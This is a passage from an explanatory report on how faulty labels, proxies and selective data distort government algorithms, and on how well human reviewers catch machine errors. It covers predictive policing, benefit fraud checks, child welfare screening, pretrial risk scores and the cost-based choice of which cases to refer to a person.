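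HMRC probably also accepted some people who were not eligible. After the first complaints, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence. If HMRC trained a model on these outcomes, the model would learn to predict whether people answer letters as well as whether they had emigrated.

Wrong labels also distort tests. Take a question with two possible answers and a model that is right 95 percent of the time. Suppose that 10 percent of the test labels are wrong, at random. The model agrees with the label when both are right, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of cases, and when both are wrong, which happens in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent. It therefore appears to be right 86 percent of the time. If *a* is the model's true accuracy and *e* is the error rate of the labels, then

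measured accuracy = *a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e*.

A model can learn the labels' own errors, perhaps because the same officials made the same mistakes in the training and test cases. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that agrees with every label appears perfect but is right only 90 percent of the time. An agency that chose between this model and a flawless one by their test scores would pick the worse one. With random errors in 10 percent of labels, even a flawless model should score only about 90 percent, so a much higher score is a reason to suspect that the model has copied the mistakes.

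Label errors do more damage when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 claims are invalid, and officials mislabel 1 percent of both the valid and the invalid claims. They correctly label 1,980 claims as invalid, but they also label 980 valid claims as invalid. About a third of the claims labelled invalid are therefore valid, even though 99 percent of all labels are accurate.

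Asking several models for an answer does not solve the problem. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, and compared the results with labels from human coders. Each set-up agreed with the coders on about 70 percent of questions. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the coders gave a different one. Agreement among versions of one model cannot show whether the model or the coders were wrong in each case.

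Yorke also found that one set-up's measured accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, with no change in its answers, when only the questions on which every set-up agreed were counted. An agency that drops disputed cases from a test will get an inflated score in the same way, and its staff will still have to deal with such cases after launch.

Officials may also use a language model's labels to judge whether a programme works. Suppose a model reads case notes to identify families that received a home visit, and the agency compares how visited and unvisited families fared. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) analyses how the model's mistakes affect such a comparison. If the mistakes are unrelated to how families fared, they make the difference look smaller. For example, if 20 percent of the families labelled as visited were not visited, and 10 percent of those labelled as unvisited were, a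 true difference of 10 points appears as 7. If the mistakes are related to how families fared, the measured difference can be too large or have the wrong sign. This could happen if caseworkers wrote longer notes about families in trouble and the model found visits more easily in long notes.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A proxy can mislead even if every record is accurate. Lum and Isaac (2016) tested police data on drug crime in *To predict and serve?* by comparing 2010 drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. They based the estimate on a national health survey, which they applied to a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but arrests were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

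Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. For each day of 2011, the algorithm chose places for extra patrols. It had no data on race, but it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. The algorithm predicted where the police would record drug crime, because its data showed where they had recorded it before. An officer who received its map would have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

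The study was a simulation, and no police force followed its forecasts. Its benchmark is also a proxy, since people do not always use or buy drugs near home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. The benchmark is therefore reasonable but not exact, and an error in it would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

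One way to find a bad proxy is to ask what could change the recorded quantity without changing what it is meant to measure. Extra patrols raise arrests without raising crime. Past health spending is a poor proxy for medical need because little is spent on people who cannot get to a doctor, however ill they are. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual income to estimate what people had earned each fortnight, which gives wrong figures for anyone with irregular work.

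### Learning only from the cases someone examined

Bail decisions are the standard example of selective labels. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can learn whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Developers know these outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released. Similarly, a fraud team has findings only for the claims it investigated.

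*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that training only on known outcomes can fail when an agency keeps retraining the model on the people it accepts. In one example, everyone the model accepts turns out well. Retraining then pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because there are no outcomes for rejected people to counter that push.

Correction is harder still if the official saw something that the data omits. Two defendants may have identical records, but the judge may have released only one because of what a relative said in court. The released defendant's later behaviour is a poor guide to what the other would have done if released. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range. To get a single figure, analysts must assume that the recorded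 facts account for who was released, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

If investigators examine 1,000 of 10,000 claims and find 300 wrong, the total number of wrong claims could, without further assumptions, be anywhere from 300 to 9,300. If the agency then checks 500 of the other 9,000 claims at random and finds 10 wrong, it can estimate that about 180 of those 9,000 are wrong, for a total near 480. *Hidden Tails* (2026) takes a similar approach to rare, severe losses. It calculates how much learning each additional outcome would narrow the range, so that an agency can spend its budget on the cases that reduce uncertainty the most for their cost.

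### How patrols produce their own evidence

Selective labels become more dangerous when a model also chooses which cases to examine next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves this with a simple mathematical model of one police officer and two areas. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for those recorded in the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. An area with more records therefore gets more visits, which produce more records.

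If a visit uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually spends every day in the second area. If the rates are identical, the long-run split of the officer's days depends on chance and the initial records, so the officer never learns that the rates are the same.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the data no matter where the officer goes. The table applies the formula from Ensign and colleagues to the areas with rates of 10 and 11 percent.

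| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Long-run share of patrols in the 11 percent area |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52%, equal to its share of crime |

The danger therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. Victims report most burglaries themselves, while police learn of drug possession mainly by looking for it. Ensign and colleagues also show that a police force can adjust its data on discovered crimes before entering it into the software, so that the model learns the true rates.

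A field trial in Los Angeles supports the distinction. From 2011 to 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. The inputs were burglaries and vehicle crimes, mostly reported by the public. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the share of arrests by ethnic group between the two kinds of day. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's areas, but so did recorded crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

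Mohler had helped develop the PredPol algorithm, but the random assignment makes the comparison stronger than a simulation. The experiment shows that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' choices did, but it cannot show whether those choices were fair. It did not measure stops or searches, and it ran for less than a year in each division, which is a short time for a feedback loop to develop. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted if a police force uses arrests or discretionary crimes as inputs to the algorithm.

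Newer work suggests that the loop can arise without advanced software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, also developed a feedback bias. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it could become worse over a longer one. In some versions the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. A police force therefore cannot assume that a finding from one city applies to its own.

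Crime reports from the public are selective too. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, that predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police. Using these reports removes much of the officers' influence on the data, but not the effects of mistrust of the police or poor access to them.

Fraud teams can create the same loop. Suppose 2 percent of claims are wrong in both the north and the south of a country, and investigators examine 900 random claims in the north and 100 in the south. They should find about 18 wrong claims in the north and two in the south. If developers use the number of confirmed frauds, the north looks nine times as bad and will get even more investigators. Dividing by the number of claims examined corrects this, but only where someone has examined enough claims of each kind, which is why DWP's randomly chosen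 control group is valuable for its benefit advances model.

### Whether more data helps

More data of the same kind reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose 2 percent of claims are wrong, but auditors always overlook a quarter of the wrong ones. A random audit of 1,000 claims would put the error rate at about 1.5 percent, give or take 0.75 points. An audit of 100,000 would also put it at about 1.5 percent, but give or take only 0.08 points, which would make officials more confident in the wrong figure.

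If clerks mislabel one in ten training cases at random, the right label is still the most common one for each type of case, and a model can learn it from enough examples. But if they always mislabel the same type of case, the model will learn the mistake, and more examples labeled the same way won't correct it.

To reduce a systematic error, an agency needs data from a source that does not share it. When HMRC expanded its travel data from one year of flights to five, some errors became more likely, such as enquiries about children who had not been born at the time of the trip. HMRC later added ferry and rail records, which supplied some of the missing return journeys.

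### Repairs and their limits

*Checking against an independent source* is often the quickest way to correct live data. When HMRC restored a simplified payroll check in late 2025, it cleared 5,327 claimants, 22 percent of all those under enquiry. But payroll records do not cover self-employed people, so a self-employed parent with the same missing record of a return flight had to prove residence another way. An agency should check whom its second source leaves out before treating a missing match as evidence.

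How an agency acts on a doubtful record matters as much as the record itself. Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll data first and given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payment. Claimants were ineligible in almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by late July, compared with 39 percent in the first rollout. The higher share is encouraging but may not last, because most of the almost 4,100 enquiries HMRC had opened were still open, and early closures in the first rollout were a poor guide to the final figure.

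Documentation helps people find faults that no single case file shows. A useful record covers who collected the data and why, whom the data leaves out, how officials decided on the labels and what has changed since. OMB requires the larger US agencies to plan for data "traceability", the ability to track and audit the datasets behind their AI. Many agencies started with poor records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of 20 agencies' lists of their own AI systems. Documentation also helps only if someone acts on it. HMRC knew about the limits of the travel data and still removed its main protection against them.

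*Relabelling a sample* shows how far to trust the labels. Trained officials decide a random set of old cases afresh, with full evidence and without seeing the original answer. If they find that 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, the agency can rearrange the accuracy formula:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

A measured accuracy of 86 percent then becomes (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 95 percent. The correction fails if the model repeats the errors in the labels, so the agency should also compare the model's outputs directly with the new answers. Relabelling takes experts' time, and officials who follow the same mistaken guidance as their predecessors will repeat their mistakes.

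Collecting the missing cases is the most direct remedy for selective labels, but it can harm people. Random benefit checks burden some honest claimants, and a court cannot release defendants at random just to learn what they would do. Where deliberate sampling would be wrong, analysts may have to report a range of possible values and say that they cannot narrow it with the data they have.

*Declining to build* is the right choice when the only available label measures the agency's own past behaviour and nobody can collect a better one. Forecasting drug possession from arrests nearly fits this description, since few people report the offence. Declining does not make existing practice fair. The Baltimore results suggest that a police force that rejects the software but keeps sending officers to old hot spots would still have much of the problem.

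### The documents a language model receives

An agency that buys a general-purpose language model usually cannot inspect or change the data the vendor trained it on. But the agency can control what the model receives when an official uses it, such as policy manuals, guidance and the file on the person concerned. In a common setup called retrieval, software searches these documents and passes the most relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer.

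*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes retrieval failures from generation failures. If the search returns last year's income limit, which is a retrieval failure, even an excellent model may give an outdated answer, and the agency has to fix its documents or its search. In a generation failure, the model misreads the right page, so cleaning up the documents will not help. An agency can tell the two apart only if it records the passages the model received.

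These documents can have most of the familiar faults. A manual may be out of date, someone may have scanned a stranger's letter into a claimant's file, or the guidance may not cover an unusual family. A reviewer who can open the cited passages has a fair chance of noticing an old date or a wrong name, but will not see a relevant document that the search missed. Staff can estimate how often the search misses documents by asking questions whose answers they know are in particular documents and counting how often it finds those documents.

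AI-generated text can also add errors to case files. If an official saves a faulty summary to a claimant's record, the next search may return it alongside the original documents, and a later summary may repeat the error as if two sources supported it. Agencies can reduce this risk by labeling generated text and excluding it from searches until someone has checked it against the originals.

Contracts determine whether an agency keeps the benefit of correcting its data. OMB tells agencies to retain sufficient rights to government data and to improvements such as cleaning and labelling. It also advises them to stop vendors from using the data to train commercial products without express permission. Without such terms, an agency could pay to correct its records and then lose the corrected version when it changes supplier.

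## What reviewers catch and what they miss

Correcting data reduces wrong outputs but never eliminates them, and agencies rely on reviewers to catch the rest. How well this works depends on the share of wrong flags that reviewers clear and the share of correct flags that they clear by mistake.

In the earlier example, a model flagged 6,500 of 100,000 benefit claims, 1,600 correctly and 4,900 wrongly. Suppose reviewers clear 60 percent of the wrong flags and 10 percent of the correct ones. That leaves 1,440 correct flags and 1,960 wrong ones, so precision rises from 25 to 42 percent. If reviewers clear only 20 percent of the wrong flags, 3,920 of them remain and precision rises only to 27 percent. In both cases, reviewers also clear 160 incorrect claims that the model had flagged, in addition to the 400 that the model missed.

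If *p* is the precision before review, *c* the share of wrong flags that reviewers clear and *m* the share of right flags that they clear by mistake, then

precision after review = *p* × (1 − *m*) / (*p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)).

Review raises precision only if reviewers clear a larger share of the false flags (*c*) than of the correct ones (*m*). If the two shares are equal, precision stays the same however many flags reviewers clear.

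For *c* to exceed *m*, reviewers need information or judgment that the machine lacked. Their review helps to the extent that their errors differ from the machine's. Suppose half of the 4,900 wrong flags come from a faulty wage record that the reviewers also consult and trust. If they clear none of those and 60 percent of the rest, they clear 1,470 in all, and precision reaches only 30 percent.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the same point more generally in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. An algorithm predicts from recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. A judge knows those facts and also sees things that nobody recorded, such as signs of remorse, which is why a human reviewer is useful. But irrelevant influences, such as fatigue and a defendant's manner, can also sway the judge, so the review may be unreliable.

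### When reviewers know no more than the machine

Reviewers do badly when they have little information of their own. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 students to predict from short personal profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. Each student could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's. Some students had to accept the estimate, while others could adjust it.

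Students who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66 percent of the time, and those who could chose it 7 percentage points more often. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that adjustments reduced accuracy, although the loss was not statistically significant for estimates from the model. Students were also less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. They had only a short profile to work from, so they had little way of telling which estimates were far off.

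In a larger experiment, the European Commission had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. One AI was designed to be fair and another discriminated. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias.

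This result is less surprising than it sounds, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and someone who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing it. To find it, an agency has to compare results across groups. The professionals' motives also mattered. In interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

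### Accepting the advice that fits

Automation bias leads to omission errors, when a reviewer misses a problem that the machine did not flag, and commission errors, when a reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a London example of commission errors, in which police officers using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

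The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. One person can show both faults, depending on the advice. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers, using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This protects the public when the officer's intuition is sound and the software is wrong, but it also means that a fair system may do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

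Two other experiments gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later version with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, so it may not hold generally.

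In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. This is reasonable, since a middling score gives little information, but it means that a miscalculated extreme score can do the most damage.

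### Checking advice against the documents

Reviewers do better when they can check a recommendation quickly. When someone sues over a debt and the other side never responds, a court can issue a default judgment for the side that sued. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment after human review without AI. They found that 4 percent had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and that in 10 percent the court should have awarded less.

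The researchers then built an assistant from a language model. It checks a case against seven legal requirements, recommends a finding on each, and links its answers to highlighted passages in the court filings. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant were right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those without it, and took 26 percent less time per requirement. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for one fact. For example, accuracy in judging whether the evidence supported the stated debt balance was 95 percent with the assistant and 86 percent without it.

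Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also followed some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right. This affected few cases per requirement. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time, and students using it were right about one percentage point more often. Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was statistically significant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the assistant helps reviewers than that reviewers make its results more accurate.

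The results may not carry over to the court. The students were new to the work, had more time than court staff and worked through a checklist, which probably helped both groups. They also used the assistant in a single session, whereas staff who have found it accurate for months may stop opening the highlighted passages.

A reviewer who does not open the source cannot catch this kind of mistake. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary said something completely different from the original. The social worker noticed only because they read it, and the participant thought the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

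### When the screen showed the wrong score

Allegheny County provides the best field evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong output. Screeners at its child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a risk score. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is at least 18 out of 20, the tool also marks the report as a mandatory investigation, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to close it.

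For a time, a software fault gave the model wrong inputs, mainly zeros in place of real values. Screeners therefore saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the displayed scores with the ones the model should have produced.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 percent of the others. Of the reports they investigated, more than half in the first group led to services, compared with 15 percent in the second. The screeners had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score left out.

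Screeners were less successful with mistaken flags. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They were more likely to override a mistaken flag, but they still investigated most families who had one. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because what the caller said can be reason enough to investigate.

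Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a fuller analysis under the same main title, that the fault did not affect reports at random. Reports with scores that were too low may have been riskier in ways that were obvious from the call. After adjusting for the type of allegation, the individual screener and the month, they still found compelling evidence that screeners avoided omission errors. They also found a hint of commission errors where the tool displayed a mistaken flag, but the 41 such reports were too few to settle the matter.

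The screeners may have succeeded because their information did not contain the error in the model's data. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the county's records, which still held the correct values where the model had received zeros. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records themselves. It is not known whether staff who have always worked with a score would do as well.

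Reviewers also changed who came under investigation. According to Fogliato and colleagues, screeners using the tool investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. The screeners' decisions therefore kept the gap at 9 points, the same as before the tool was introduced, instead of letting it widen to 15.

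### Judges who often disagree

Many American judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. One of the best-known tools, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and eight facts about criminal history. It rates the risks that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, each on a six-point scale, and adds a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The court combines these results with other considerations to make a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

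Researchers tested the PSA in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so the two sets of cases should have been alike. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared the judges' decisions and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of their choices between release and cash bail. A separate trial in Utah, described in *Triage Score* (2026), also recorded everything the judge could see, so researchers can compare the judge alone, the judge with advice and the algorithm alone.

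Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. Green is more critical and reports that judges in several US jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release, which raised detention rates, and that judges have often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score.

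Selective labels make it hard to show that these overrides were mistakes, since nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The scores are also far from perfect, so a judge who disagrees with one may well be right. Studies of six pretrial tools rated their ability to tell higher-risk from lower-risk defendants between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Green's evidence on race is more troubling, because the difference would be justified only if what judges know beyond the score varied systematically between Black and white defendants.

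Judges may also accept errors more readily in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland courts, where human mistakes had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly light but to discount those that were mistakenly heavy.

### How to read an override rate

Agencies often report how frequently reviewers override a system, because the figure is easy to collect. The figure means little unless the agency also knows how often the system was wrong. The table shows four hypothetical teams, each reviewing 6,500 flags.

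| Reviewers | Override rate | Precision before review | Precision after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear 60% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones | 48% | 25% | 42% |
| Clear flags at random | 48% | 25% | 25% |
| Clear every wrong flag and no right ones | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Clear flags at random | 2% | 98% | 98% |

The first two teams have the same override rate, but only one helps. The third is perfect and overrides almost nothing. In Poland, job centre staff rarely changed the category that a computer had assigned to an unemployed person. The categories may have been good, or staff may have had no time to question them or not dared to. The override rate alone does not show which explanation is right.

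Regulators sometimes treat a low override rate as a warning. Green notes that under European and British data protection guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A low rate is a sensible reason to investigate, and frequent overrides are some evidence that reviewers are independent, which was the issue in the SCHUFA case. But an agency that set a target for overrides would encourage reviewers to reject good advice.

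It is more useful to measure separately how often reviewers override wrong outputs and how often they override right ones. In Allegheny, screeners closed 43 percent of the reports that the tool had mistakenly marked as mandatory, compared with 34 percent of all reports marked as mandatory. Researchers could calculate this only because they later learned what the scores should have been. Other agencies would have to relabel a random sample of cases to make the same comparison.

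### Explanations, training and accountability

Many policies require systems to explain their outputs so that reviewers can judge them, but the evidence that explanations help is weak. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions well, and others in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendations.

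A recent trial by Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, was more encouraging. In it, 48 people without expertise made parole decisions in three ways: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic about the AI's possible ethnic bias. Decisions made with the graphic were significantly less biased than unaided ones, but only marginally less biased than those made with recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups, so most of the benefit may have come from fair advice. They also generated the graphic's bias figures at random, so the trial tested how people respond to a warning, not whether a real system could give an accurate one.

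Pointing reviewers to evidence seems more useful than describing the machine's reasoning. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Worledge and colleagues' own results fit this pattern, but every student in their trial who had the AI assistant also had its citations, so it is unclear from the trial how much the citations contributed.

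None of these recent trials isolates the effect of training. In the default judgment trial, both groups took the same course. Older research that Green cites found that training reduces some automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to check the machine's output. The Allegheny evidence suggests that training people to do the job without the tool may help more than training them to distrust it, although nobody has tested this directly.

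De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older research that found less automation bias among people who must answer for their decisions. It also matters which decisions they must answer for. Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation but not to accept one. That rule guards against carelessly closing a serious report, but it also makes agreement easier, and the hint of automation bias appeared in reports flagged for mandatory investigation. An agency that requires written reasons only for overrides creates the same incentive to agree.

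Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants and received AI advice either before or after doing so. Wrong advice affected their judgments, particularly when it came first. Fogliato and colleagues describe the wider evidence on this method as mixed, and forming a view first uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save. DWP goes further and hides the risk score from officials altogether.

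### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Green argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms is a mistake. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. An agency often adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to judge when the algorithm is wrong.

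Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look safe and shifts the blame to junior officials. After face recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief's department had chosen to use the technology. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a second opinion when criticised. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use risk scores in sentencing provided they kept their discretion, and it upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it cannot change a decision. The same objection applies to OPM's argument for exempting reviewed hiring tools.

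*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises a similar concern about Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers. According to a public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say, which the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may rely on Avola too much because they believe it simply applies the law.

Green would keep reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm in two stages before they use it. First, the agency must show in writing that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. It would test the oversight in a laboratory, initially with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system, and plan to monitor those officials after launch. If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm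 is unreliable, people should decide without it. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's case. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology this way.

Reviewers did help in some cases, which weakens Green's first objection. An algorithm can predict better than people on average and still make mistakes that people can spot, as the Allegheny screeners did when the model lost information that they could see. Green acknowledges that study but treats it as an exception. The default judgment trial, which came after his article, is a second exception. In both, reviewers could consult the original evidence, while the students predicting test scores had almost none. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Green's: reviewers are unreliable unless they have the means to find the errors.

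His second objection holds up better because it does not depend on reviewers failing. Even a perfect reviewer of individual cases cannot decide whether the police should use face recognition at all. But his examples show only that officials use oversight to defend systems, not that they would have abandoned those systems without it. Rejecting an algorithm also does not guarantee good decisions, as the court's record on default judgments without one shows.

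Green's remedy also has difficulties. Fogliato and colleagues warn that people may treat a hypothetical report of child abuse differently from a real one, so laboratory tests can make oversight look better or worse than it is. Public approval takes time, and an elected body may approve a bad system. The requirement to produce evidence first is easier to defend, and the Los Angeles project comes close to meeting it. Its researchers tested the assistant with law students and are now planning, with the court, a year-long study of its use in real default judgment reviews.

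## Using scarce reviewers where they matter most

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they can consult the original evidence, but that takes time, and some agencies say they no longer have the staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference on October 21, 2026 that cuts to staff and contractors had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Rojas would let AI agents do the work and report back if they have few privileges and the agency continuously monitors its networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, defended the human in the loop at the same event. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult is still responsible for the consequences (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

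Phogat is right that an agency remains responsible however it staffs the work. But an agency without enough reviewers to check every case has to decide which cases most need human review.

### What the hours allow

Suppose a full-time reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for casework. Then

reviewers needed = cases × minutes per case / (60 × 1,500).

Reviewing 100,000 benefit claims at 30 minutes each would take 33 reviewers, and at five minutes each, it would take almost six. An agency with five reviewers could give every claim 4.5 minutes. If it reviewed only the 6,500 claims that the model in the earlier example flagged, it could spend 69 minutes on each, but nobody would review the 400 wrong claims that the model missed.

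*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check only the income in a food assistance case, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. Neither leaves time to telephone the applicant. When an agency says that a person reviews every case, dividing staff hours by the number of cases quickly shows how much time each review gets, and therefore what it can include.

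### When a case should go to a person

Let *q* be the machine's chance of error in a case, *r* the reviewer's chance of error in the same case, *k* the cost of a review and *L* the cost of a mistake. If the agency accepts the machine's output, its expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it refers the case, it pays *k* and still has an expected loss of *r* × *L*. Referral is cheaper when

*q* > *r* + *k* / *L*.

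The table applies this rule to a review that costs $40 and a reviewer who errs 1 percent of the time.

| Cost of a mistake | Refer if the machine's chance of error is above |
|---:|---:|
| $10,000 | 1.4% |
| $1,000 | 5% |
| $100 | 41% |
| $50 | 81% |

A machine that picks the likelier answer to a yes-or-no question should be wrong at most half the time. If cases go to a person only when the estimated chance of error reaches 81 percent, a person will never see a yes-or-no case.

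The two kinds of mistake may need different cut-offs. If wrongly refusing a claim costs $5,000 and wrongly paying one costs $300, the agency should refer a proposed refusal to a reviewer when the chance of error is above 1.8 percent, but a proposed payment only when it is above 14 percent. This is one reason to have officials decide on refusals while software approves most payments, as DWP does with benefit advances.

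The cut-off has to be based on reviewers' error rate for the specific kind of case, because cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people. If reviewers misread 30 percent of blurred foreign pay slips, the cut-off for a $10,000 mistake rises to 30.4 percent. Asking the applicant for a clearer copy may then do more good than a review.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

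Researchers have built two families of methods on this rule. In one, selective prediction, the machine makes a prediction only when its confidence is high enough. Chow worked out the best cut-off decades ago by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of making no prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage, the share of cases for which the machine makes a prediction, and risk, its average loss on those cases, which an agency trades against each other.

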